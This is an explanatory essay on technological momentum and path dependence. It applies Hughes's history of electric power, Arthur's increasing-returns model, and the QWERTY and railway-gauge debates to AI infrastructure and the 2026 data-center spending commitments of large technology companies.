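# Technological momentum and path dependence in AI infrastructure and paradigms

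## What technological momentum and path dependence mean

Technological momentum is the tendency of a mature technical system to continue in the same direction because of the capital, skills, organizations and interests attached to it. The American historian Thomas Hughes introduced the term in 1969 and developed it in *Networks of power*, a 1983 history of electrification in the United States, Germany and Britain. Path dependence, a related idea from economics, means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present costs and preferences. The economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur gave the idea its modern form in the 1980s.

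Both ideas are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies are building data centers, designing chips and training engineers around one family of methods. Some people conclude that AI's course is already set. Hughes's work on electricity gives reasons both to take that view seriously and to doubt it, and provides most of the vocabulary for debating it.

### Electricity in Chicago, Berlin and London

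Hughes trained as an engineer before turning to European history. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *Thomas P. Hughes*, one of his engineering professors, Frederick Morse, taught that designers of a power system should consider its social, financial and political surroundings. Hughes applied this idea in his histories, studying whole systems rather than individual machines. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) included in an electric power system its turbines, dynamos and high-voltage grids, along with utility company management, university departments of electrical engineering, investment banks, regulators and public opinion. *American Genesis* (1989) describes Henry Ford's car business as a system that included blast furnaces, mines and railroads as well as Ford's financial, labor and sales organizations. Scholars use the term "large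 technical system" for a network of this kind, in which equipment, organizations, rules and skills work as a whole.

Early in the twentieth century, Chicago drew its electricity from several large turbine stations joined in a single system. Greater London had 65 utilities and 70 generating stations, which averaged a little over 5,000 kilowatts each. They supplied current at ten frequencies, with 32 voltage levels for transmission and 24 for distribution. Hughes remarked that a Londoner might use different kinds of electricity to make toast, work in the office, walk home under street lamps and read in the evening. Berlin relied on a few large stations in the city center, according to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*.

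London's electricity was expensive and Londoners used little of it. Part of the trouble was a low load factor, the share of a system's capacity that its customers use over time. A generating station costs its owner nearly as much idle as running. A station that only lights offices is mostly idle at night, while one that also powers streetcars and lights homes spreads its cost over many more hours. Serving a larger and more varied area makes it easier to keep the machines running, and *Momentum*, an introduction to Hughes's concept, gives this as the reason power grids grew to cover continents.

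Hughes concluded that Parliament kept London from building a large electricity network. He rejected technical explanations because British physics was excellent, British universities taught electrical engineering about as well as German and American ones, and London's small stations were well designed, with equipment from all three countries. From 1882, a series of laws kept electricity supply within local government boundaries, because a parish or county could neither regulate nor buy a network that crossed its borders. The Institution of Electrical Engineers complained that these boundaries were "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a mid-1980s interview in American Heritage, Hughes described the episode as a culture defending itself against a technology that did not suit its values. He titled his book's chapter on London "The Primacy of Politics",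 the one on Chicago "The Dominance of Technology" and the one on Berlin "The Coordination of Technology and Politics".

A comparison of three cities cannot isolate a single cause, and in the interview Hughes called the attachment to local government one reason for the delay. The further claim that the patchwork held back London's industry while Chicago's grew is harder to establish, since the two cities differed in many ways besides their power supply. But the comparison is strong evidence against the idea that the dynamos and transformers of the day dictated one form of network, because engineers with access to much the same equipment built very different ones.

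### How a system grows

Hughes divided the life of a large technical system into phases that overlap and do not always come in order. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018) restate these phases in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*. In the invention and development phase, an inventor finds engineers and financiers for a new device. During technology transfer, people carry the system to other places, as Edison's associates took electric lighting from New York to Europe. Growth follows, then momentum, and in the final phase the system settles into a recognizable style.

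System builders push a system through these phases by joining technical and social parts into a working whole and extending it. A system builder can be a person, a firm or a state. Edison designed an entire lighting system around the bulb. Samuel Insull, who managed and financed Chicago's utilities, put together dams, control centers and power lines. Hughes's *Managing Change*, a study of regional power networks between 1910 and 1930, argues that an entrepreneur of technology treats finance, new institutions and political power as means of getting the technology into use, while a business entrepreneur usually treats the technology as a means to something else. System builders also tend to absorb sources of uncertainty, for instance by buying suppliers.

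Much of their effort goes into reverse salients, parts of a growing system that have fallen behind and hold back the whole. Hughes took the phrase from a college lecture on the battle of Verdun. In Edison's lighting system, the reverse salient was the short-lived filament. On warships it was the magnetic compass, because iron hulls and electric motors disturbed the needle and longer-range guns magnified the resulting errors. Elmer Sperry and other inventors solved this with the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields don't affect. A lack of finance or a hostile local government can also be a reverse salient. Hughes called inventions that fix such a problem within the existing system conservative, because they help the system continue on its established path. When a problem can't be fixed within the system, a radical invention may start a competing one. Edison's direct current was costly to distribute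 over long distances, and the industry eventually switched to alternating current.

Technological style is Hughes's term for the features a system takes on from local conditions. The example in American Heritage is the small European car of the 1950s, which made sense where gasoline was expensive and governments taxed engine size. In electric power, London's patchwork and Chicago's unified network were two different styles.

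### Between determinism and social construction

Hughes described momentum by analogy with physics. A system has mass (its machines, structures and organizations), velocity (its rate of growth) and direction (its goals). Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, traces these terms through 25 years of Hughes's writing. None of them has a unit of measurement, and Shields suggests the more modest approach of comparing a system with its own past and with similar systems, and listing the forces now working for and against each of its goals.

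Technologies gain momentum because people who have invested in one way of doing things have reasons to continue with it. Sperry, for example, seldom found an established manufacturer willing to drop a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital, so he often had to start a new company to make a new device. Hughes's 1969 article traced the same behavior on a larger scale at the German chemical firm IG Farben. During the First World War, chemists and engineers at BASF, later part of Farben, mastered high-pressure chemistry, and afterwards they looked for other uses for it. They settled on making gasoline from coal by hydrogenation, a process that adds hydrogen. Farben built a plant for this at Leuna in 1926, and by 1931 it was producing 100,000 tons a year. The Depression ruined the market. In December 1933 Farben signed a contract to supply the Nazi government, partly,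 Hughes argued, because it wanted to save Leuna.

If the only evidence of momentum is that a system kept going, momentum is just another word for persistence. The concept explains more when a historian can identify commitments independently of the system's survival, such as a plant with no other customer or a staff expert in one process, and then show people acting to protect them. The Farben study offers some evidence of this, but it is a single case, and a government preparing for war had many other ways to win a supplier's cooperation.

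Two older positions frame the debate. Technological determinism holds that technology drives society. The historian Lynn White, for instance, argued that the stirrup made a new kind of mounted warfare possible and that feudalism followed. Social construction holds that society shapes technology. Its standard example is the early bicycle, whose design came out of the competing demands of sports cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men. Most historians of technology have moved away from determinism, but it remains common in public debate. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticizes the politician Bernie Sanders, and nearly every other influential American who talks about AI, for describing AI as an independent force acting on people.

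Hughes argued that social forces do more to shape a technological system when it is young, and that the system does more to shape society as it matures. One of his examples was EBASCO, an American electric utility holding company of the 1920s. Outside conditions mostly shaped the company at first, but it later mostly shaped its surroundings, until the Great Depression broke its power. The London case also fits this pattern. Parliament began legislating in 1882, when public electricity supply had barely started, and the effects were still visible in the network decades later. Hughes's theory is more than a compromise between two schools, because it predicts that the same pressure will achieve more early than late.

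In his later work, Hughes held that a system with momentum is not autonomous and can be resisted. His 1969 article had come close to the opposite view. It called momentum a "compelling dynamic force", and Shields sees in its last paragraph a company driven by a power it did not understand. But Hughes wrote in 1987 that large systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum" and in 1994 that momentum "is not irresistible". *American Genesis* gives cases where events checked or redirected a mature system: gasoline shortages changed the design of American cars, and the Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear power. Sovacool and colleagues note that war can have the same effect, as can social and regulatory movements when technology is changing at the same time. They add phases after Hughes's last one, in which builders reconfigure a mature system, rivals contest control of it, or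 it declines, as streetcars did in the United States and coal did in Britain.

### Path dependence and its three conditions

Momentum belongs to a system that already exists. Path dependence describes a process, and the process begins with chance and choice. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, defined a path-dependent sequence as one whose eventual outcome can owe a good deal to remote events, some of them accidental. The paper's example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters partly to stop the type bars of an early machine from jamming, and the arrangement outlived the problem. (Economists still argue over whether a better keyboard lost.)

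Railways show the process more clearly. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian, traces the standard distance between rails, 4 feet 8½ inches, to George Stephenson, who had used it on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for steam railways. Engineers have usually preferred a wider gauge, but over half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's.

David named three conditions that together make such an outcome stick.

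Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system have to fit each other, so replacing one requires changing the rest. Train wheels have to fit the track, for example, and a typist's training has to match the keyboard.

Increasing returns mean that an option becomes more attractive as more people use it. A railway benefits from using the same gauge as its neighbors because trains can run straight through. Likewise, as more offices bought QWERTY typewriters, typists had more reason to learn the layout, which made the machines a better purchase for other offices.

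The remaining condition is investment that is hard to reverse. Typists could not cheaply retrain, but manufacturers could easily change the keys on their machines, so in the 1890s the manufacturers adapted to the typists. A switching cost is what a user, developer or firm must spend or lose to move to another option, and the manufacturers adapted because their switching costs were lower than the typists'.

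Puffert calls path dependence that comes only from durable equipment the most trivial kind, because it lasts only until the equipment wears out. None of the original railway track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is still in service, yet the gauge survives. Railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so each new part has to match the old ones. A railway that changed gauge alone would also cut itself off from its neighbors. Economists call this lock-in, a state in which no adopter gains by switching alone, even if some or all would prefer another option. Arthur's model shows how a small early lead can grow into lock-in.

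A path-dependent process can produce a system with momentum, but path dependence and momentum can each occur without the other. Some form of electric power network would probably have spread through rich countries whatever the early accidents, and it would still have been hard to redirect once banks, universities and utilities had formed around it. A keyboard layout can be locked in even without a powerful backer like the utility executive Samuel Insull. Where chance settled the outcome, there may be a better option that nobody can reach alone, and coordination might help. But if organized interests are holding a system in place, they will resist coordinated efforts to change it.

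### The layers of the AI system

An AI model is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a developer passes text, images and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. Running the model means using the finished numbers to respond to a request. Both take compute, the computing power of specialized chips. Training uses a great deal of it before the model is ready, and running the model uses some for every request.

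Most large models use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer breaks text into short pieces and calculates how much weight to give the surrounding pieces when processing each one. During training it can do this for many pieces at once, which suits chips that perform thousands of multiplications in parallel.

The whole arrangement has six layers.

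| Layer | What it contains | What it has to fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power and buildings | Power plants, grid connections, data centers, cooling | The electricity use and heat of the chips |
| Chips | Processors, memory, the links between them | The building below and the software above |
| Software | Programming tools that turn a model's mathematics into instructions for chips | Particular families of chips |
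| Model designs | The transformer and its alternatives | Operations that chips and software perform quickly |
| Models | The numbers that training produces | The design that the developer trained |
| Interfaces | Chat windows, and connections through which other programs send requests | The models' inputs and outputs, and users' habits |

The right-hand column shows David's technical interrelatedness. Cloud companies, chip designers, investors, university departments and regulators surround the equipment, which is why the economists Simone Vannuccini and Ekaterina Prytkova could apply Hughes's scheme to AI. But some layers are more tightly connected than others. A cloud company can often put new chips into an old building, and a developer can put a new model behind the same chat window overnight. Rewriting years of software for an unfamiliar chip is much harder. So AI could be firmly committed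 at one layer and still quite open to change at the next.

### Growth, pace and form

People who call AI unstoppable may mean that it will keep growing, that it will grow as fast as it does now, or that it will keep its present form. These are separate claims, and the first can be true when the other two are false. London electrified, for example, but more slowly than Chicago, and for decades it had a different sort of network. Local government had a large effect on the pace and form of electrification but did not prevent it.

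For AI, growth covers the number of users and the money, compute and work that go into it. Pace is how quickly those increase and the models improve. Form includes whether models are transformers, whether they run in a few giant data centers or on many small machines, and whether people use them by chatting. A rule that made developers wait between large training runs would change the pace, possibly without changing the form. A cheaper successor to the transformer might change the form but not the pace, or it might speed up growth while making some of today's equipment obsolete.

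Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about another. Heavy spending on data centers is a good reason to expect more AI, but it is a poorer guide to how fast models will improve, which also depends on research. It provides little evidence about whether the transformer will last, since the same buildings could house chips for another design.

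## How increasing returns lock in a choice

A technology can stay dominant because it is the best one available, or because it got ahead early and later users had good reason to follow. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, an early lead can decide which one dominates even when everyone chooses sensibly. Economists accept the model's arithmetic, but they have argued since the 1990s over how often this happens in real markets.

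### A race between two technologies

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Some drive on the left and some on the right until one side gets well ahead by chance, and then everyone else joins it. The winning side need not be the better one. Nobody could have predicted the winner from the drivers' preferences, because something as small as a dog running into the road may have decided it. Once everyone drives on the left, a small payment to individual drivers won't move them to the right.

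Arthur modeled this process by imagining people who replace their old machines one at a time. When a machine wears out, its owner has to choose technology A or B immediately, and then keeps it. Half the people lean toward A and half toward B, and they choose in random order. In the version Arthur published in 1989, each person gets a payoff of 10 from the technology they lean toward and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the one they choose. The extra 0.1 represents increasing returns, which might arise, for example, because earlier customers helped the manufacturer find faults and cut costs, or because there are more people to exchange files with.

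At first, everyone follows their own taste. A person who leans toward B values A at 8 + 0.1 × (A's adopters) and B at 10 + 0.1 × (B's adopters), so they choose A once 0.1 times its lead is more than 2, which means a lead of more than 20 adopters. From then on, everyone chooses A and its lead can only grow. By the same reasoning, everyone chooses B once B leads by more than 20.

Between those limits, A's lead rises by one when someone who leans toward A arrives and falls by one when someone who leans toward B does. The two are equally likely, so the lead follows a random walk. If people facing an exact tie stick with their own taste, the race ends when the lead reaches +21, and A wins, or −21, and B wins.

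Let P(x) be A's chance of winning when its lead is x. After the next arrival, the lead will be x + 1 or x − 1 with equal probability, so P(x) has to be the average of P(x + 1) and P(x − 1). Only a straight line has this property, and it has to run from 0 at −21 to 1 at +21:

P(x) = (x + 21) / 42

A lead of 10 therefore gives A a chance of 31/42, or about 74%. For a lower barrier nR and an upper barrier nS, the general formula is (x − nR) / (nS − nR). (A technical note, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, prints B's chance here by mistake.)

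| A's lead over B | Extra payoff from choosing A, for people who lean toward A | Extra payoff from choosing A, for people who lean toward B | A's chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | −1 | 74% |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| 21 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 100 | 12 | 8 | 100% |

If the technologies start level, the race lasts 441 adoptions on average (21 × 21), so a market can look open for a long time. Until the race ends, each extra adopter a technology gains raises its chance of winning by 1/42, or about 2.4 percentage points. An observer who knows everyone's tastes can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one.

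Luck has this much influence only when tastes are almost evenly balanced. If 52% of people lean toward A instead of 50%, A wins 84% of the time from an equal start, and if 55% do, A wins more than 98% of the time. So anyone who attributes a technology's dominance to historical accident needs to show that the early contest was close. Otherwise, it is more likely that most people preferred the winner.

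### Why a late reversal costs more

The payoff columns in the table also show how large a subsidy B would need to attract adopters. When A leads by 100, the subsidy must be more than 8 per person for people who lean toward B and more than 12 for everyone else. Suppose B's backer paid each new adopter just enough to choose B, until B led by 21. The total cost would be about 10.5 from a level start, but about 525, or fifty times as much, if A already led by 100.

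Arthur concluded that governments cannot easily use subsidies to keep two such technologies, such as road and rail freight, in use together. A small subsidy to the one that has fallen behind has no effect, while a large one shifts the whole market to it and drives out the former leader. Hughes had found that the same pressure has more effect early in a system's life than late. Arthur's model produces this pattern without any utility executives or banks defending their interests, solely because later adopters benefit from earlier ones.

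Lock-in requires returns that keep increasing. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as companies use up the best dam sites. When returns diminish like this, people drift toward whichever technology is behind, and the competing technologies end up sharing the market. Arthur noted that they can also share it when increasing returns run out. If another thousand users no longer improve either technology, the leader's advantage stops growing, and people's tastes may start to matter again.

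### A better option that nobody tries

In the race above, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur's other example gives everyone the same tastes to show how a market could settle on the worse technology. A is worth 10 to each adopter, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, and B is worth 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. If both had the same number of adopters, B would be better once each had more than 30.

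Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 0.1 more to each later one, while B starts at 4 and improves only if people adopt it. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. Once A has 30 adopters, a newcomer would get 13 from A and still only 4 from B, because nobody has done the early work of improving B. Chance plays no part, since people choose A whatever order they arrive in.

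For a small market, A is the better choice because B's early adopters would receive such low payoffs. The two technologies' total payoffs are equal at 61 adopters. With 100 adopters, A yields a total of 1,495, while B would have yielded 1,885.

### Foresight and ownership

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued that somebody would normally find a way to profit from that difference. If people know the payoffs, and early adopters also benefit as the market grows, anyone who expects more than 30 adopters can choose B from the start. Arthur told them that early adopters did not benefit from later growth in the model, because each person's payoff depended only on how many had adopted earlier. They replied that people who knew the payoffs would then wait for others to go first. Arthur had ruled out waiting by assuming that everyone's old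 machine had worn out.

Liebowitz and Margolis's own solution was ownership. If A and B are towns where firms do better near other firms, a landowner in B can offer the first arrivals cheap leases and recover the money from later ones. With the payoffs above, B's owner would need to spend about 63 on the first 20 adopters, and B would then attract people unaided. (Liebowitz and Margolis print different totals for the two towns because they count adopters in steps of ten, and their figure for B is too high.) A's owner could make offers too, but B will eventually create more wealth, so its owner can afford to offer more. A company that holds a patent, or sells a new product below cost, can do the same for a technology. But if B's owner waits until A has 100 adopters, the cost of getting B started rises from 63 to about 435.

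Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, like parting one's hair on the left. In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have foreseen this. In the third degree, people end up with a worse outcome even though somebody knew of a better one and had a feasible way to reach it. They argued that only the third degree counts as market failure, and that nobody had documented a convincing example of it.

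Videocassettes are their main case. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975, with cassettes that held one hour. RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, and these could record for four hours. By mid-1979, VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the United States, despite Beta's two-year head start. Technical experts and most consumer tests found the VHS picture as good as Beta's or better, though Arthur had suggested that VHS might have won with a worse one. Puffert accepts this finding, and adds research showing that manufacturers and distributors also backed VHS because they saw others backing it. The victory of VHS strongly suggests that a modest early lead is not enough to lock in a market when a rival has a strong sponsor and a feature that customers want. But because VHS benefited from its growing popularity as well as its longer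 playing time, the case is poor evidence that increasing returns don't matter.

David replied that the category of avoidable error is incoherent. Puffert lends this some support by noting that David and Arthur use "lock-in" for a stable outcome that, if inefficient, people have no worthwhile way to escape. A locked-in error that someone could profitably fix is therefore nearly a contradiction in terms. Puffert also argues that people choosing a new technology seldom know anything close to all the payoffs, so they may lock themselves in before anyone finds out which option is better. Even when society as a whole loses nothing, firms whose standard is not adopted may lose a great deal.

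The law also affects whether a remedy is feasible. Until the mid-twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in small wagons that the economist Thorstein Veblen had ridiculed in 1915. The historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert describes, estimated that modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But coal mines and other businesses owned many of the old wagons, and regulations required the railways to carry them or pay heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. They were replaced only after the government nationalized the railways and the mines. Different rules would have produced a much better result, even though everyone involved may have behaved sensibly under the existing ones. This may not have been a third-degree case, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the rules. I think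 it is still the strongest example against the view that large gains seldom go unclaimed in markets.

### QWERTY on trial

At the start of the 1880s, the United States had barely more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Inventors soon built machines whose type did not jam, and some of these used a different layout, the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row, DHIATENSOR, had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s. Teachers first taught it on Remington's QWERTY machines, which gave that layout its early lead among trained typists.

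David also thought the industry had standardized on "the wrong system". August Dvorak and a colleague had patented a rival layout in the 1930s, and according to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They considered the tests most favorable to Dvorak unreliable, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6%. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman put it at about 10%. Puffert concludes that retraining would cost more than it was worth, so keeping QWERTY is not a market failure.

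Computers have since made the hardware part of the switch almost free. The Apple IIc, a 1980s home computer, had a button that converted its keyboard to Dvorak, and David correctly doubted that many people would press it. They would still have had to relearn how to type, for a small gain.

Journalists have often repeated the claim that Sholes designed QWERTY to slow typists down, and Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) quotes some of them. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) examined about 600 letters and other documents from the inventors' circle and found that speed was a major concern. They also explain that jams occurred when a typist used two neighboring typebars in succession, so the best layout for preventing them assigned neighboring typebars to letters that rarely occur together. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* would have used neighboring typebars in succession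 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak.

This is strong evidence that the layout was a good design for its first machine. It is weaker evidence against David's account of what happened next, when manufacturers adopted QWERTY even for machines that did not jam. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that makers of rival keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but they did not show that any did so on a large scale. The keyboard therefore supports the claim that history can determine which standard is adopted, but gives little support to the claim that being locked into that standard does much harm.

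Laboratory evidence also favors the skeptics. In a 2009 experiment, the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of participants staying with an inferior product over time, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But a laboratory cannot easily reproduce decades of training and equipment, which are much of what keeps a real standard in use.

### Railway gauge and its conversions

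Railway companies were better placed than typists to coordinate, because they were fewer and richer and employed engineers to study the alternatives. Even so, chance had a large influence on their choice of gauge. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, became a model for many others. Stephenson won the contract to build it, but his rivals had proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches.

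Later engineers tried other gauges. From the late 1830s, some chose wider track to make room for more powerful locomotives, until better locomotive designs removed most of the advantage. From the 1860s, others chose narrower track, which could follow sharp curves through mountains. By the 1870s, North America had six gauges in widespread use. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) models how railways choose gauges when they interact through a spatial network. Builders of a new line have little reason to match a gauge used a thousand miles away, so chance events can produce several regional standards instead of one.

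Where those regions met, workers had to move freight from one train to another or change the wheels. As long-distance traffic grew, North American railways merged or cooperated to remove the differences. Over two days in 1886, railroads across the American South moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track, bringing them within half an inch of Stephenson's gauge. Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its broad gauge in 1892. These conversions fit Liebowitz and Margolis's argument well, because companies that could see a gain from changing gauge found a way to organize the change.

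Other countries waited until their networks were too large to convert easily. Spain's separate gauge became a bigger handicap as its economy joined the rest of Europe's, but an estimated cost of $5 billion deterred conversion. Argentina and Australia still had three regional gauges each when Puffert wrote. Coordination has often made railways compatible, but wherever they agreed on a common gauge, they chose one of the earliest ones. Even engineers who prefer a wider gauge don't think the improvement would justify rebuilding.

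### Gateways between standards

A gateway technology is a converter or common layer that lets incompatible parts work together. A third rail lets trains of two gauges share a line, and some Spanish trains have wheels that slide along their axles to fit either gauge. In the 1890s, rotary converters let electric utilities connect direct-current equipment to alternating-current supplies, so they could adopt alternating current without scrapping that equipment.

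In *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995), Cosma Shalizi separates the cost of buying and learning something new from the cost of leaving a network that other people use. Gateways mainly reduce the cost of leaving. With a perfect gateway in Arthur's race, users of either technology would benefit equally from all earlier adopters, so A's lead would stop mattering and people would choose by their own tastes again. If the gateway passed on only half the benefit, A would need a lead of more than 40, instead of 20, to lock in the market.

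A gateway can also preserve an old standard. Trains with wheels that adjust to different track widths make Spain's separate gauge less inconvenient, which weakens the case for spending billions to replace it.

### Recognizing lock-in in AI

An AI technology is harmfully locked in only if a better alternative exists, switching costs keep people from moving to it, and the leading technology's quality does not explain its position. A large market share alone is not enough to show lock-in.

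The hardest part of establishing lock-in is showing that a better alternative existed, because a neglected technology has had less chance to improve. Some people argue that electric cars would have beaten gasoline cars if manufacturers had developed them continuously since 1900. Liebowitz and Margolis object that nobody can prove or disprove this, because nobody knows what a century of extra battery research would have achieved. For AI, a fair comparison would give the dominant approach and the alternative similar amounts of money, compute and engineering time, and check whether the alternative keeps its advantage at larger scales. An impressive result from a small prototype would be a reason to run that comparison.

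To show that switching costs are the obstacle, a researcher would need to find developers or customers who prefer the alternative and identify what stops them from switching, such as having to rewrite software or losing access to compatible tools. A gateway, such as a converter, can test this. If it removes most of the switching costs and people move, those costs were holding them back. If hardly anyone moves, as with Apple's keyboard button, the alternative may not be much better, or the main cost may be something else.

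Why the leader got ahead also matters. Fourie's *Testing for path dependence in economic history publications* describes the standard account of path dependence, in which positive feedback amplifies early events that carry little information about quality. Stephenson's job at a particular group of mines fits that description, but an early lead won in fair tests would not. The choices of new companies are further evidence, because these companies have no old equipment or code to protect. If they choose the leader even when compatibility is unimportant to them, they probably think it is better.

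Arthur's model is a useful guide, but AI markets violate several of its assumptions. The model has an endless line of small buyers, whereas a few cloud companies and AI developers buy a large share of advanced AI chips. A single order can be large enough to lock in the market, as when A and B start level and one buyer takes 21 units of A. But a large buyer can also avoid a worse option that small buyers would get stuck with. In Arthur's example of the better option that nobody tries, a company that needed 100 units would choose B without any subsidy, because its later purchases would benefit from its earlier ones.

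Arthur also assumed that nobody owns or promotes the competing technologies. But companies own most leading AI chips and models, and they can cut prices, pay developers to switch or release free software to attract users. A better option that has been neglected is therefore more likely to gain users, but the leader can also spend money to keep its lead.

The model matches AI least well on the speed of change. People in the model choose once and keep what they chose, and a technology improves only as more people adopt it. AI customers choose again whenever a new AI model or generation of chips comes out, and research can improve a technology that has few users. In the race above, a lead of 100 gives A an advantage of 8 even among people who lean toward B. If B's developers improved B by more than 8 while A stayed the same, those people would switch. But A's developers would probably improve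 A too, and sales to a large installed base help pay for their research.

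## How spending on data centers commits its owners

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, buy so many AI chips that a few of their orders could decide which competing technology gets ahead. In the third quarter of 2026, their capital expenditure on buildings, servers and other long-lived assets was over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

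How much data center spending makes AI hard to redirect depends on whether a company has already spent the money, signed a contract to spend it, or only forecast it. Money already spent is a sunk cost. The company can't recover it by changing course, but it doesn't have to spend any more. A signed contract does require further payments. A forecast doesn't bind the company, and executives often revise theirs.

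### Spending, contracts and forecasts

Amazon spent the most in that quarter, at $78.7 billion. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion and Meta $34.9 billion, which leaves at least $45 billion for Microsoft.

Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, as EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports. Their combined $720–740 billion is nearly three times what they spent in 2024, according to Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (2026). Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

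Alphabet says its spending will "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year unless the industry deliberately slows down. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts that a larger group, which includes Oracle and four Chinese companies, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

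Contracts are better evidence of commitment than forecasts. At the end of October 2026, Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in future payments promised by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The Chinese news report *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (凤凰网, 2026) divides this total into $1.3 trillion for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Alphabet's share was over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. At the end of July, Bloomberg had counted nearly $2.4 trillion for the four companies other than Oracle, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*.

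Some of this money is unrelated to data centers. Meta's total includes consumer devices, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licenses. But Bloomberg left out existing leases and debts. The companies also define their commitments differently, so the combined total is a rough guide to scale, and the individual totals are a poor basis for ranking the companies.

The Wall Street Journal reached a similar total of about $3 trillion in August, but for nine companies, including the chip suppliers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. It compared this with about $600 billion of capital expenditure over the previous year, according to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026). The Journal's total overlaps with the earlier one, so adding them would count some amounts twice. The Journal's total may itself count some equipment twice, once in a chip company's order for parts and again in a cloud company's order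 for the finished chips.

Alphabet reported $924 billion in future purchases and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that have not started, on its October earnings call, which Fitzgerald quotes. The purchases alone equal more than four years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, though they also cover energy and inventory.

The companies used to pay for most of their construction out of current earnings, but that is getting harder. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Oracle, whose free cash flow turned negative earlier, expects it to stay negative until 2028. It plans to have suppliers finance some of its equipment and customers pay in advance, so they too will have money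 tied up in its data centers.

### How long each commitment lasts

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. It spent the remaining 35% on data centers, which have expected lives of seven to 40 years. If a company spent $100 in the same proportions and wrote off an equal part of each asset's cost every year, after six years the servers and networking equipment would have a book value of zero, and the data centers would have a book value of between $5 and $30.

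A lease can commit a company for as long as owning a building would. In August 2026, the same five companies had promised about $1.09 trillion for leases that had not yet begun, mostly on data centers, according to Reuters figures in StartupCafe's *Companiile mari de tehnologie își asumă obligaţii de peste 1.000 miliarde dolari* (2026). Under accounting rules, a lease appears on the tenant's balance sheet only when it starts, and the leases already there came to $285 billion, about a quarter as much.

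Oracle is the most exposed. It had $260 billion of leases due to start between its 2027 and 2029 financial years, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Oracle rents computing power to other companies, and 中财网's *AI数据中心热潮下巨头背负1万亿租赁重压* (2026) notes that it has warned its leases may not match its customers' contracts. If a customer leaves after a few years, Oracle will still owe rent on the building.

It can be hard to say how long a company has committed itself to a data center, as with Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own most of the project, and Meta owns a minority share. The joint venture raised about $27 billion by selling bonds. Meta will lease the site from 2029 for four years, with the option to extend to 20, and its rent will help repay the bondholders.

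Meta has formally committed itself for four years, at a disclosed cost of about $12.3 billion. But if it leaves before the full 20 years are up, it has to compensate the bondholders for any losses. Meta considers such a payment unlikely and hasn't recorded it as a liability. The cost of leaving would presumably depend on what another tenant would pay for the site. It would be low if demand for computing were strong, but could be very large after a collapse in AI spending, when Meta would have the most reason to leave.

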